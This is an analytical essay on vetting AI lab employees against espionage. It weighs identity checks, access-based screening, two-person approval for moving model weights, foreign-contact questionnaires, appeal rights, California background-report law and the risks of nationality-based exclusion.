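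To catch a stand-in, a lab has to check that the person doing the work is the person who enrolled. It could hand over the laptop in person, compare the new employee's fingerprints or face with the enrollment record, and bring remote staff into the office every few weeks. A helper could unlock a laptop each morning for someone abroad, but would have trouble discussing that person's code at the office.

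Impersonating an employee who comes to the office most days would be much harder, so the risk is mainly with remote staff and outside contractors. The FBI (2025) noted that contract work is a common way for North Koreans to get IT jobs. A lab that carefully identifies its own employees but lets a contractor send anyone would leave a large gap in its screening.

Identity proofing does not detect someone with genuine papers whom a foreign service has recruited. As far as anyone knows, all four employees in the Twitter, Google and OpenAI cases used their own names, and so did Ana Montes. A US soldier who let North Koreans use his identity would also have passed, because he was who he claimed to be.

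The identity check is still one of the better measures to copy. It can expose one kind of planted applicant whom a criminal check would miss, and it treats everyone the same, with no questions about relatives or nationality. It is also fairly cheap. In 2007 a port card cost the applicant $132.50, including the background check.

### Access as the trigger

Applicants for a port worker's card must certify that their duties require unescorted access to secure areas, so a shipping company's accountant who never enters one would not normally need a card. Even so, when enrollment began, the National Employment Law Project expected the requirement to cover as many as 1.5 million people, including administrators and rail workers.

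The card shows that someone is eligible to enter, but the port still decides whom to admit. A lab could likewise separate the two decisions, so that passing a check would not by itself give someone access to any files.

Some labs have started to restrict access to parts of their buildings, much as ports do. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, describes turnstiles at OpenAI and a Meta building that staff from outside its Superintelligence Lab cannot enter. Even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers may help keep recording devices out of meeting rooms, but they do not protect files that an employee can open from home.

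For files, the secure area is a set of permissions. To identify who is inside it, a lab would list every account that can read or copy the model weights, then add anyone who could give themselves that ability, such as administrators who can change permissions, reset a colleague's password or restore a backup. The nuclear access rule is a precedent for this because it covers electronic access.

Suppose 900 of the invented lab's 5,000 staff can read its main code, and 60 of those can also copy the weights. Foreign intelligence services have targeted people with access, so four of the five spies are among the 900, and two of those four are among the 60. The lab uses the same check as before, which flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of everyone else.

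| Who gets the check | People checked | Spies among them | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 5,000 | 5 | About 250 | 1.6% |
| Staff who can read the main code | 900 | 4 | About 45 | 7% |
| Staff who can copy the weights | 60 | 2 | About 3 | 36% |

If the lab checked only the 60, it would make so few mistakes that it could investigate each one properly, but it would leave three spies unchecked. The rise in the last column depends on spies being more common among people with access. If they were spread evenly through the staff, the share would stay at about 1.6 percent, and the narrower check would only reduce the number of inquiries.

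The trigger suits the weights much better than the code. Few people need to copy the weights, but hundreds may need to read and change the code every day, and much of a researcher's value comes from knowing what other teams have tried. A lab could split the code into smaller parts, but someone debugging a training run may need to follow a fault through several of them. Without a split, "people with sensitive access" could include most of the technical staff.

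Permissions also tend to accumulate. An engineer who moves to a new team may keep the old team's access because nobody removes it. The port rule partly addresses this for workers on temporary visas, whose cards expire when they leave the job, whatever date is printed on them. A lab could extend this to everyone by ending a person's permissions whenever they change teams.

Tying the check to access also changes when it happens. An employee who joins as a web developer and moves to the weights team four years later would be checked at the move, when the check might find a foreign tie that did not exist at hiring. It would not catch someone recruited by a foreign state after the move.

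### Limits that apply to everyone

Access controls can reduce the damage a spy does even if every check has missed them. They also help against honest employees' mistakes and outsiders who have stolen a password.

Someone without a port card can still enter a secure area with an escort. A lab can similarly escort a technician who comes to repair a server, and it can use software to let a researcher query a model without being able to copy the weights. The researcher can still do most experiments, and the lab has less need to know whether the researcher has debts or relatives in China.

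Two-person approval is for the few people who need to move the weights. The system acts on one employee's request only after a second employee approves it. If two of the 60 are spies and one of them makes a request, an approver picked at random from the other 59 has about a 1.7 percent chance of being the second spy. If employees could choose their own approvers, two spies who knew about each other could get around the rule every time.

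An honest approver who doesn't read the request is probably a greater danger. If one improper request in five gets through this way, a spy who tries five times has about a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though each refusal gives someone a chance to notice. The approval rule also becomes impractical if it covers too much. If 900 people each needed approval to open 20 code files a day, their colleagues would have to review 18,000 requests a day. Software teams often require a second person to approve changes to code, which guards against errors and sabotage but doesn't stop people from reading the code.

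Two-person approval may also protect employees. According to Constantin, Anthropic warns in its filing that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. An employee whose parents are under threat could truthfully tell a foreign officer that they can't copy the weights without a second person's approval. The officer might ask for something else, but would have less to gain from the threat.

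Access logs cover the everyday reading that nobody can approve in advance. They record who opened or copied which files, when, and how much. Google found Linwei Ding's uploads in its logs, but only months later. To stop a theft in progress, someone has to review the logs quickly, and administrators must not be able to delete records of their own activity. Like reports from colleagues, logs are more useful when each job has narrow permissions. They are weakest against a patient insider who takes or memorizes only what the job requires.

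### How a port worker challenges a refusal

Any system that can take away access will sometimes take it from the wrong person. When TSA first refuses a port worker, it explains in the refusal letter how to appeal. The worker has 60 days to reply, ask for more time, or request the material behind the decision, which TSA then has 60 days to provide. The worker gets another 60 days to answer, and TSA has 60 more to decide, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2017). The process can take eight months without extensions.

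In an appeal, a worker argues that TSA has made a mistake. If a record lists an arrest but not the acquittal that followed, the worker asks the court or police force to correct it and sends TSA the corrected version. The National Employment Law Project reported that workers had won 99 percent of appeals in the hazardous-materials program, which uses the same check. The figure is old, and people with a weak case may not have appealed, but it suggests that many of the initial refusals rested on bad records.

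A waiver is for people who accept that their record is accurate but argue that they are not a threat. TSA considers the circumstances of the crime, any restitution, and other evidence such as letters from employers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for waiver of criminal offenses, immigration status, or mental capacity standards* (2022) allows waivers for most listed crimes, including murder, but not for espionage, sedition, treason or terrorism. If TSA refuses a waiver, the worker can ask an administrative law judge to review the decision. Legal help can be expensive; the National Security Law Firm, for example, charges $2,495 for a first appeal or waiver request and extra for a case before a judge.

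If TSA revokes a card immediately because of an imminent threat, it may also tell the employer. The worker can appeal in the same way, but has no card during the appeal and may be unable to work at the port for months.

### When the evidence is secret

The appeal process works fairly well for criminal records because the evidence is a document about a particular event. The worker can read it, knows whether it is accurate, and can get a court to correct it. A suspicion of espionage may rest on an intercepted call or a source inside a foreign intelligence service. Showing that evidence to the suspect could expose the source, and some of the sources Robert Hanssen betrayed to Moscow were executed. It would also alert a real spy, who could then stop, destroy evidence or leave the country.

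A worker whom TSA rejects because of its intelligence searches can appeal and then go to a judge, but TSA does not disclose classified information and may withhold other protected material. The waiver rule does not cover these findings. An innocent worker could therefore have to prove that he is not a threat without knowing why TSA thinks he is. For example, he might spend his appeal explaining a trip to Beijing when TSA's actual concern is a former roommate he has forgotten.

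In the early years, some people had even less protection. *NTSB Refuses to Review FAA "Security Threat" Revocations* (Reigel, 2003) describes how a pilot could lose a license after a TSA threat finding with no real chance of review. The rules have since improved in some cases. Under a 2024 rule in the eCFR, a panel of the Transportation Security Oversight Board can hear an appeal from a judge's ruling on a threat finding.

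People with clearances generally have stronger formal rights. Before a final refusal, defense contractors' employees should receive specific reasons, a chance to respond, and notice of their right to a hearing and to question witnesses against them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program*. These rights have exceptions, and the case stops once the person no longer needs access. An employee whose company moves him to other work may therefore never get the chance to clear his name.

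None of these federal appeal rules would apply if a private lab withdrew an employee's permissions, so the lab would have to decide for itself how much protection to offer. If the suspicion came from a government agency, the lab might not know much more than the employee. Few managers are likely to have the clearance to read the evidence, and the agency might tell them only that the employee is a concern.

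One partial substitute is an independent reviewer with a clearance, who could read the secret evidence and test it on the employee's behalf. The reviewer could check for mistaken identity, ask how reliable the source is, and press the agency for a summary the employee could answer. Some labs have people with the right background. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. But former officials don't necessarily keep their clearances, and a reviewer from outside the company would be more independent. The employee would still have to trust someone else to find any flaws in evidence he can't see.

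The lab could also respond to the suspicion by examining its own records. If the logs show that the employee copied files without a work reason, the lab can show him those logs and base its decision on them. Logs with nothing unusual in them would offer only some reassurance, because a careful spy might leave the same record.

Reassignment is the gentlest option when the evidence is worrying but too weak to justify dismissal. The lab could move the employee to work that doesn't require access to the weights or unreleased research, at the same pay, and set a date to review the decision. This would harm an innocent employee less than firing would, and it avoids turning a spy into an angry former employee like Edward Lee Howard. But an agency that is still investigating may ask the lab to delay the move.

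Moving an innocent researcher away from the most advanced models could damage their career, even at full pay. Colleagues may guess the reason, especially if most of the people the lab moves have family in the same country. The Energy Department's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016) clarifies that the department can suspend access in an emergency before completing some of the usual steps. A lab could do the same but limit the harm by restoring access after, say, 60 days unless the agency convinced the independent reviewer to extend the suspension.

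## What would screening for foreign intelligence ties require, and what would it cost?

A foreign-influence check reviews the contacts, travel, money and obligations that a foreign state could use to recruit or pressure someone. The port, airport, chemical and bank programs do not require one, so an AI lab that copied them would have to add it. The lab can write the questions and collect the answers on its own. The main reason to involve the government is that the lab usually can't tell which of an employee's foreign contacts work for an intelligence service.

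### What the check would ask

Clearance holders already have to disclose foreign travel and contacts. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires staff with Energy Department clearances to report personal foreign travel before they leave. If an emergency or an unplanned crossing into Canada or Mexico makes that impossible, they must report the trip as soon as they return. They must also report anything suspicious that happened and any unplanned dealings with foreign governments, companies or citizens beyond a tourist's ordinary contacts.

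A lab could cover similar ground with a short questionnaire for everyone in a sensitive job, who would update it when something changed. It might ask about:

- pay, grants, gifts or consulting fees from anyone outside the company, including payments to relatives
- posts, shares or unpaid roles in foreign companies and institutions
- applications to a foreign government's talent program
- repeated contact with foreign officials, or with anyone who keeps asking about the employee's work
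- foreign travel, and who arranged or paid for it
- debts, court cases, threats or other pressure that someone abroad could use

If they had answered their employers' questions honestly, Ahmad Abouammo would have told Twitter about the luxury watch from a Saudi official, and Linwei Ding would have told Google about his company in China and his application to the Shanghai talent plan. Neither man was likely to be honest, but a false answer would have given the company definite grounds to act once it learned the truth, whereas a friendship with a foreign official is only a reason to ask more questions.

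The questions about approaches may be the most useful. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that warning signs include a relationship that develops unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) adds that an approach may begin at a conference or through a business introduction. These signs concern the other person's behavior, so they apply equally to employees from any country.

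### The "substantive contacts" test

The lab also needs a rule for judging the answers. One possible model is section 126.18 of the arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). That section, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* (eCFR, 2026), lets a foreign company share unclassified American defense technology with employees who are nationals of other countries. The company must either rely on a clearance from its own government or have these employees sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries on a restricted list.

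Such contacts include regular travel to a listed country, a home there, a salary or other continuing payment from there, business relationships with its people, and continued allegiance to it. Recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals also counts. The company must keep its screening records for five years.

Nationality alone does not bar anyone. The State Department adopted the rule in 2011 to end requirements that had forced companies to collect data on employees' nationalities and birthplaces, according to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011). Those requirements had conflicted with foreign privacy and labor laws.

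The test leaves a lot to judgment. *Frequently Asked Questions* from DDTC, the State Department office that administers the rules, calls it "a discretionary standard" and tells companies to seek the office's opinion only as a last resort. It also confirms that companies need to screen only employees who require access and have no clearance. A lab could use the same kind of trigger for its model weights.

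In practice, the test is closer to a nationality rule than it looks. The company must presume a risk if someone has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China. That presumption would apply to an engineer who left Shanghai at 22, phones her parents there every week and visits them each spring. It would probably apply to most researchers who grew up in China and have living parents.

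No law applies section 126.18 to the staff of an American lab, so a lab would be free to change the section's test. It could keep the parts about payments, business roles and officials, and decide that contact with family is not a concern on its own. It would also need to drop the country list. Saudi Arabia, a major buyer of American arms, isn't on the list, so the test as written would not have covered any of the Saudi contacts in the Twitter and OpenAI cases.

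### What only a government knows

A lab can ask these questions, but it has trouble checking the answers. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that a technology company cannot tell whether a new employee draws a second salary from a program tied to China's military. Tom Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage. He pointed out that foreign entities have no legal duty to disclose state backing or intelligence obligations, and that front companies and talent recruiters can operate legally in the United States.

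The government might know things about a worker's contacts that the worker doesn't. Suppose China's Ministry of State Security recruited a business executive who was in a relationship with the head of an AI chipmaker, and US surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. The chipmaker's head could answer every screening question truthfully without knowing that she worked for the ministry.

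In principle, the government could keep a list of suspected foreign agents and match names against it, as TSA does with the terrorist watchlist. The White House's *Integration, Sharing, and Use of National Security Threat Actor Information* (2017), a presidential memorandum issued that October and known as NSPM-7, ordered something close to this. (An unrelated September 2025 memorandum has the same number.) It directed agencies to build systems for sharing identity information about five kinds of threat, including "foreign intelligence threat actors". That category includes people whom the government knows or appropriately suspects to be spying against US national security interests.

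That definition could cover someone who steals model weights for a foreign state. The memorandum also allows agencies to share information with private companies where appropriate and lawful. Officials were to choose one agency to run the system for each category, and Chesney (2017), in *NSPM-7*, thought this could lead to a turf war. Chesney described the plan as an extension of the government's methods for sharing the identities of suspected terrorists.

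It is unclear whether the government ever built the foreign intelligence category, but it has made some progress on another category, organized crime. The FBI's Threat Screening Center manages the terrorist watchlist, according to GAO (2026). It changed its name from the Terrorist Screening Center after expanding into threats such as transnational organized crime, according to Punjab Outlook's *The Terrorist Screening Center Changes Name to the Threat Screening Center*. So the watchlist model can extend beyond terrorism, at least to groups whose members the government is willing to name to other agencies.

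### Matching contacts as well as employees

Matching employees' own names would find only those whom the government already suspected, and few recruited insiders would be among them. Matching the names of employees' contacts seems more promising. It might have exposed the consultant who courted the hypothetical engineer in Singapore, but only if the engineer had named him. Many employees probably would name such a contact at the start, before they had anything to hide.

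This would produce false matches too. If 900 people with access to a lab's main code each declared ten foreign contacts, the agency would have 9,000 names to check. If one name in 1,000 wrongly matched an entry on the list, there would be nine false matches, few enough to investigate. The number would grow quickly if the lab asked people to declare every foreign friend, or if the agency had only common names without dates of birth.

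Secrecy is a harder problem, because a foreign intelligence service could use the check to test whether the Americans had identified its officers. It could have an insider declare a contact with one officer and wait to see whether the insider lost access. An American agency would foresee this, and might report no concern about a contact it was watching. A clean result would therefore be weak evidence that a contact was harmless.

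Lyons proposed a more public alternative. The government would designate talent programs, front companies and other organizations as tools of economic espionage, and Congress would make it a crime to knowingly take money from them. A lab could then compare employees' declared employers and funders with a published list. This avoids most of the secrecy, though an organization could evade the list by changing its name or paying people through a new company. Officials would also need enough unclassified evidence to defend each designation. Lyons noted that the Chinese company Xiaomi had successfully challenged a different US designation because the Pentagon lacked such evidence.

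### Who proposes what

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) comes closest to a complete plan for foreign staff. It starts from export law, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Companies in fields such as aerospace and semiconductors manage such transfers with technology control plans, which set out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for personnel screening in these plans, along with management commitment, physical and information security, training and self-evaluation.

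Just Security proposes scaling the screening to each person's access. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would get a review of their substantive contacts. The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something like a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. The lab would also log employees' prompts to its internal models and the responses, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file.

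The plan suits its purpose of keeping foreign staff working within export law. It leaves out American citizens, which is an obvious gap in a defense against espionage. Abouammo was a citizen, and so were Ana Montes, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers every position at a lab. It comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort involving security engineers from the leading labs. Security Level 5 is RAND's term for protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

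The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Staff at every level complete a "Private SF-86", a questionnaire modeled on the government's clearance form but checked against records that a private company can lawfully obtain. From the third level up, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the top two levels, they must also give notice of travel, and investigators interview them and their references. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, far more often than a nuclear plant does.

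Giving the full questionnaire to everyone seems excessive. At the invented lab, about 4,100 of the 5,000 forms would come from people who can't read the main code. Keeping the completed forms would also be dangerous, because a file of employees' debts, relatives and private troubles would be very useful to a foreign intelligence recruiter. Hackers widely believed to be Chinese stole such records on more than 21 million people from the US government in a breach disclosed in 2015.

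Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited". They leave open whether a lab can reach this level of security without the government, which might help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law. They also don't settle how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study that introduced the security levels, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that two agencies design the screening: CISA, which ran the chemical program, and DCSA, which investigates clearance applicants. He argues that labs will not spend enough on their own, because a theft harms many people besides the company and because a lab that invests heavily in security may fall behind its rivals. CISA doubts it has the authority to restart the chemical program, so it would probably need a new legal basis if it were to run the checks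 as well as design them.

| Proposal | Who gets the deepest check | What the check adds on foreign ties | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Security | Foreign staff who could move weights or disable safeguards | Substantive contacts, then clearance-style review and continuous vetting | Keeps sensitive evidence and sends the lab a recommendation |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Anyone with custody of the weights | Questionnaire, interviews, and duties to report contacts and travel | Left open |
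| Nevo | Staff with access to sensitive systems | Not specified | Designs the screening |
| Lyons | Federal contractors and grant recipients, plus staff whom technology companies choose to check | Foreign-influence check | Requires or authorizes the checks and overrides state law |

### What labs already do, and what it costs

The leading labs have begun to build counterintelligence teams. Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026, up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16. Ma takes these figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, as compiled by Reuters. The counts probably include people who track outside hackers as well as those who watch for insiders, so they don't show how many people vet staff.

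Some AI labs do work on insider threats. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its employees, and it told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, according to Constantin. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. In these accounts, neither company explains what it asks about foreign ties when vetting staff.

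Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Suppose an investigator at the invented lab spends two weeks on each of the 60 people who can copy the weights, and a reviewer spends two hours on the questionnaire of each of the other 840 who can read the main code. Repeating this every year would take about four full-time staff, whose salaries would total roughly $800,000 to $2 million. A leading AI company can easily afford that. It might have more trouble finding the staff, since Christopher Falkenberg, a security consultant and former Secret Service agent, told Reuters that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply.

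### California's law on background reports

Most leading labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. Before an employer orders one from an outside agency, it must tell the applicant the report's purpose, nature and scope, name the agency, and explain how to see the file, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*. The applicant must also give written permission. If the applicant asks for a copy, the employer must send it within three business days of receiving the report, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.16*.

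Under Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), an employer that breaks the rules owes each person their actual damages or, except in class actions, $10,000, whichever is greater. If the invented lab made the same mistake with all 900 people and each sued separately, it could owe $9 million plus legal costs.

Lyons told the Senate that the law effectively prevents companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it describes. He wants Congress to override the law and give technology companies federal authority to run these checks.

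His objection holds for some evidence, but it overstates the obstacle. The law does not stop a lab from asking about foreign contacts. If a report records only that an applicant consults for a firm in Singapore, the applicant learns nothing new. The problem arises when the report adds that an American agency suspects the firm, which a private investigator would rarely know. The agency that prepares a report may also be able to protect some of its sources, at least under the older text in Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009).

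A lab could reduce the conflict in two other ways. First, the notice and copy rules do not apply if an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025). A lab that found unexplained downloads could therefore investigate without notifying the person, but it could not plausibly claim to suspect every applicant. Second, the lab could have its own staff conduct interviews and review questionnaires. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) says the law covers an employer's own inquiries when they involve certain public records, such as arrests and court judgments. Interviews seem to fall outside that rule, but other privacy laws might still apply, and Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois as an unresolved question.

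### Keeping the evidence with the government

Just Security suggests a narrower solution, in which the government keeps the sensitive evidence and sends the lab only a recommendation about access. An employee would consent to the check and declare their contacts, the lab would pass the names to an agency, and the agency would compare them with what it knew. The lab would then have no secret report to disclose. If state law still prevented this, Congress could override only the conflicting procedural rules, and only for defined sensitive jobs.

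This protects the agency's sources, but the lab and the employee have to deal with evidence they can't see. An independent reviewer with a clearance could only partly solve that problem. It would help if the agency could recommend something short of refusal, such as keeping the employee away from the weights or interviewing them again about a particular period.

NSPM-7 sets a useful precedent by requiring agencies to have lawful procedures and safeguards in place before they use threat information in a way that is likely to deny someone a benefit or protected interest. It is uncertain whether a researcher's access to a private company's model would count as such a benefit or interest, so a vetting agreement should state the requirement explicitly.

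### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Instead of checking people's contacts, a lab could exclude foreign nationals, as Anthropic briefly had to do. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a license to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and blocked its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Just Security.

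The letter was an export control, not a staff vetting program, but it shows that nationality is a crude test. It would have cut off a Canadian engineer on a work visa but presumably not an American engineer who secretly worked for China. Permanent residents also do not count as foreign persons under the export rules, so a researcher could regain access the day a green card arrived, even though their relatives, friends and debts had not changed.

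Nationality carries some information, since three of the four men in the Twitter, Google and OpenAI cases were foreign citizens. If 2,000 of the invented lab's 5,000 staff were foreign nationals, including four of its five spies, excluding every foreign national would remove those four spies and 1,996 innocent people. The invented hiring check also caught four spies, but it flagged about 250 innocent people and excluded none of them automatically.

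Foreign services could adapt to the rule by concentrating on American citizens, which would make it less effective. All 209 people in PERSEREC's espionage study were American citizens. A duty to obey a foreign government also doesn't distinguish spies from other foreign nationals. Lyons stresses that Chinese citizens risk imprisonment under China's 2017 intelligence law if they refuse to cooperate, but the law applies to every Chinese citizen at a lab, so it doesn't help identify which of them an intelligence officer has approached.

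### The risk of losing researchers

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. MacroPolo, a research group, found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Just Security, which cites both figures, also says MacroPolo found that 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China now work at US institutions. That share seems very high given that China has a large AI industry of its own, so it may describe only a select group.

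None of these figures measures the share of foreign nationals at an AI lab. The 70 percent figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Still, a policy that drove away even a modest fraction of these researchers would probably cost the labs more than any vetting office would.

Excluded researchers also take their knowledge with them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* cites the case of Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The United States detained and deported him in the 1950s because it feared he supported the Chinese Communist Party, and he went on to build China's ballistic missile and space programs. One Cold War case doesn't show how often this happens, but a lab that dismissed a researcher over a cousin in Beijing would put someone who knows its methods on a job market where China actively recruits.

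The best reply is that careful vetting can prevent broader exclusion. Administration officials had discussed barring foreign employees at US labs from the most advanced models before companies objected, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites. If a lab can show that it has examined a researcher's contacts and found nothing concerning, it has a better argument for letting that person work. This depends on keeping the deep check limited. A researcher may accept an interview about outside income to get access to the weights, but not a yearly inquiry into their whole family just to work in the building.

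### Discrimination and the China Initiative

Even a test based on contacts would fall mostly on people with families abroad, and the government's record gives them reason to worry. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage and hidden ties to China. Under it, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026).

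Some of its cases succeeded. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of tax offenses and of lying about his part in a Chinese talent program. According to Lyons, a Chinese university paid him $50,000 a month. Lieber was born in the United States, so a nationality check would not have flagged him, but a question about outside income would have required him to disclose the payments or lie about them.

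Many of the cases against the scientists rested on what they had failed to disclose. The Federation of American Scientists notes that prosecutors struggled to link concealment to espionage in court, and that Beijing used the failed prosecutions to divide the US government from academics and Asian Americans. People leave things off forms because they forget, misunderstand the question or fear the reaction. A lab should therefore talk to the worker about an omission, and punish only deliberate lies about something that matters.

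The number of scientists the initiative drove away is harder to measure. The Federation of American Scientists cites recent surveys suggesting that as much as 75 percent of the scientific community is looking for opportunities overseas, but it links the current exodus largely to cuts in research funding, so the figure can't be blamed on security checks.

Research funding offers some guidance on avoiding a repeat. The Pentagon has to assess a researcher's outside funding and affiliations, but it does not refuse a grant merely because an American researcher has written a paper with someone based in China. Sternstein reports, however, that an inspector general found only two people overseeing the vetting of 27,000 research awards. The Pentagon now plans to have computers do the screening. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, said such tools should support human analysts, who can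 judge context and intent. A lab that does a few dozen deep checks a year doesn't need to let software decide.

A lab could also make the check useful to the employees it worries about. Lyons, who insists that the target should be China's party-state and not Chinese people, wants researchers under pressure to be able to report it and receive protection instead of prosecution. Nevo similarly calls for clear procedures for staff to tell the government about threats. An engineer whose parents have had a visit from the police will be less likely to report it if the last employee who mentioned a foreign contact lost access the same day.

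### Giving the government leverage

If the government helps a private company vet its workers, officials could gain influence over whom it employs. The June letter showed how much pressure they can already apply. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* reports that Anthropic's models were shut down for nineteen days. It also describes a secret framework for giving the government early access to new models. The framework developed without published criteria or deadlines, and labs probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

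A secret recommendation about an employee would be even harder to resist. Suppose an agency advises a lab against keeping a safety researcher who has criticized a military contract. The lab can't see the evidence, and if it keeps the researcher and a theft follows, people will blame the lab.

Some safeguards would make abuse harder. The agency that gives the advice should not also buy the lab's products or license its exports. The agreement could limit checks to named jobs and require the agency to publish each year how many people it advised against. Just Security calls for a clear, public framework for vetting foreign employees, so labs don't have to infer the rules from letters to individual companies.

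Refusing all government help would not free a lab from government pressure, since the Commerce Department did not need a vetting agreement to write to Anthropic. A lab that distrusts the government could instead run the questionnaire itself and ask an agency only about specific contacts that worry it. This would keep most of its employees' private information from the government.
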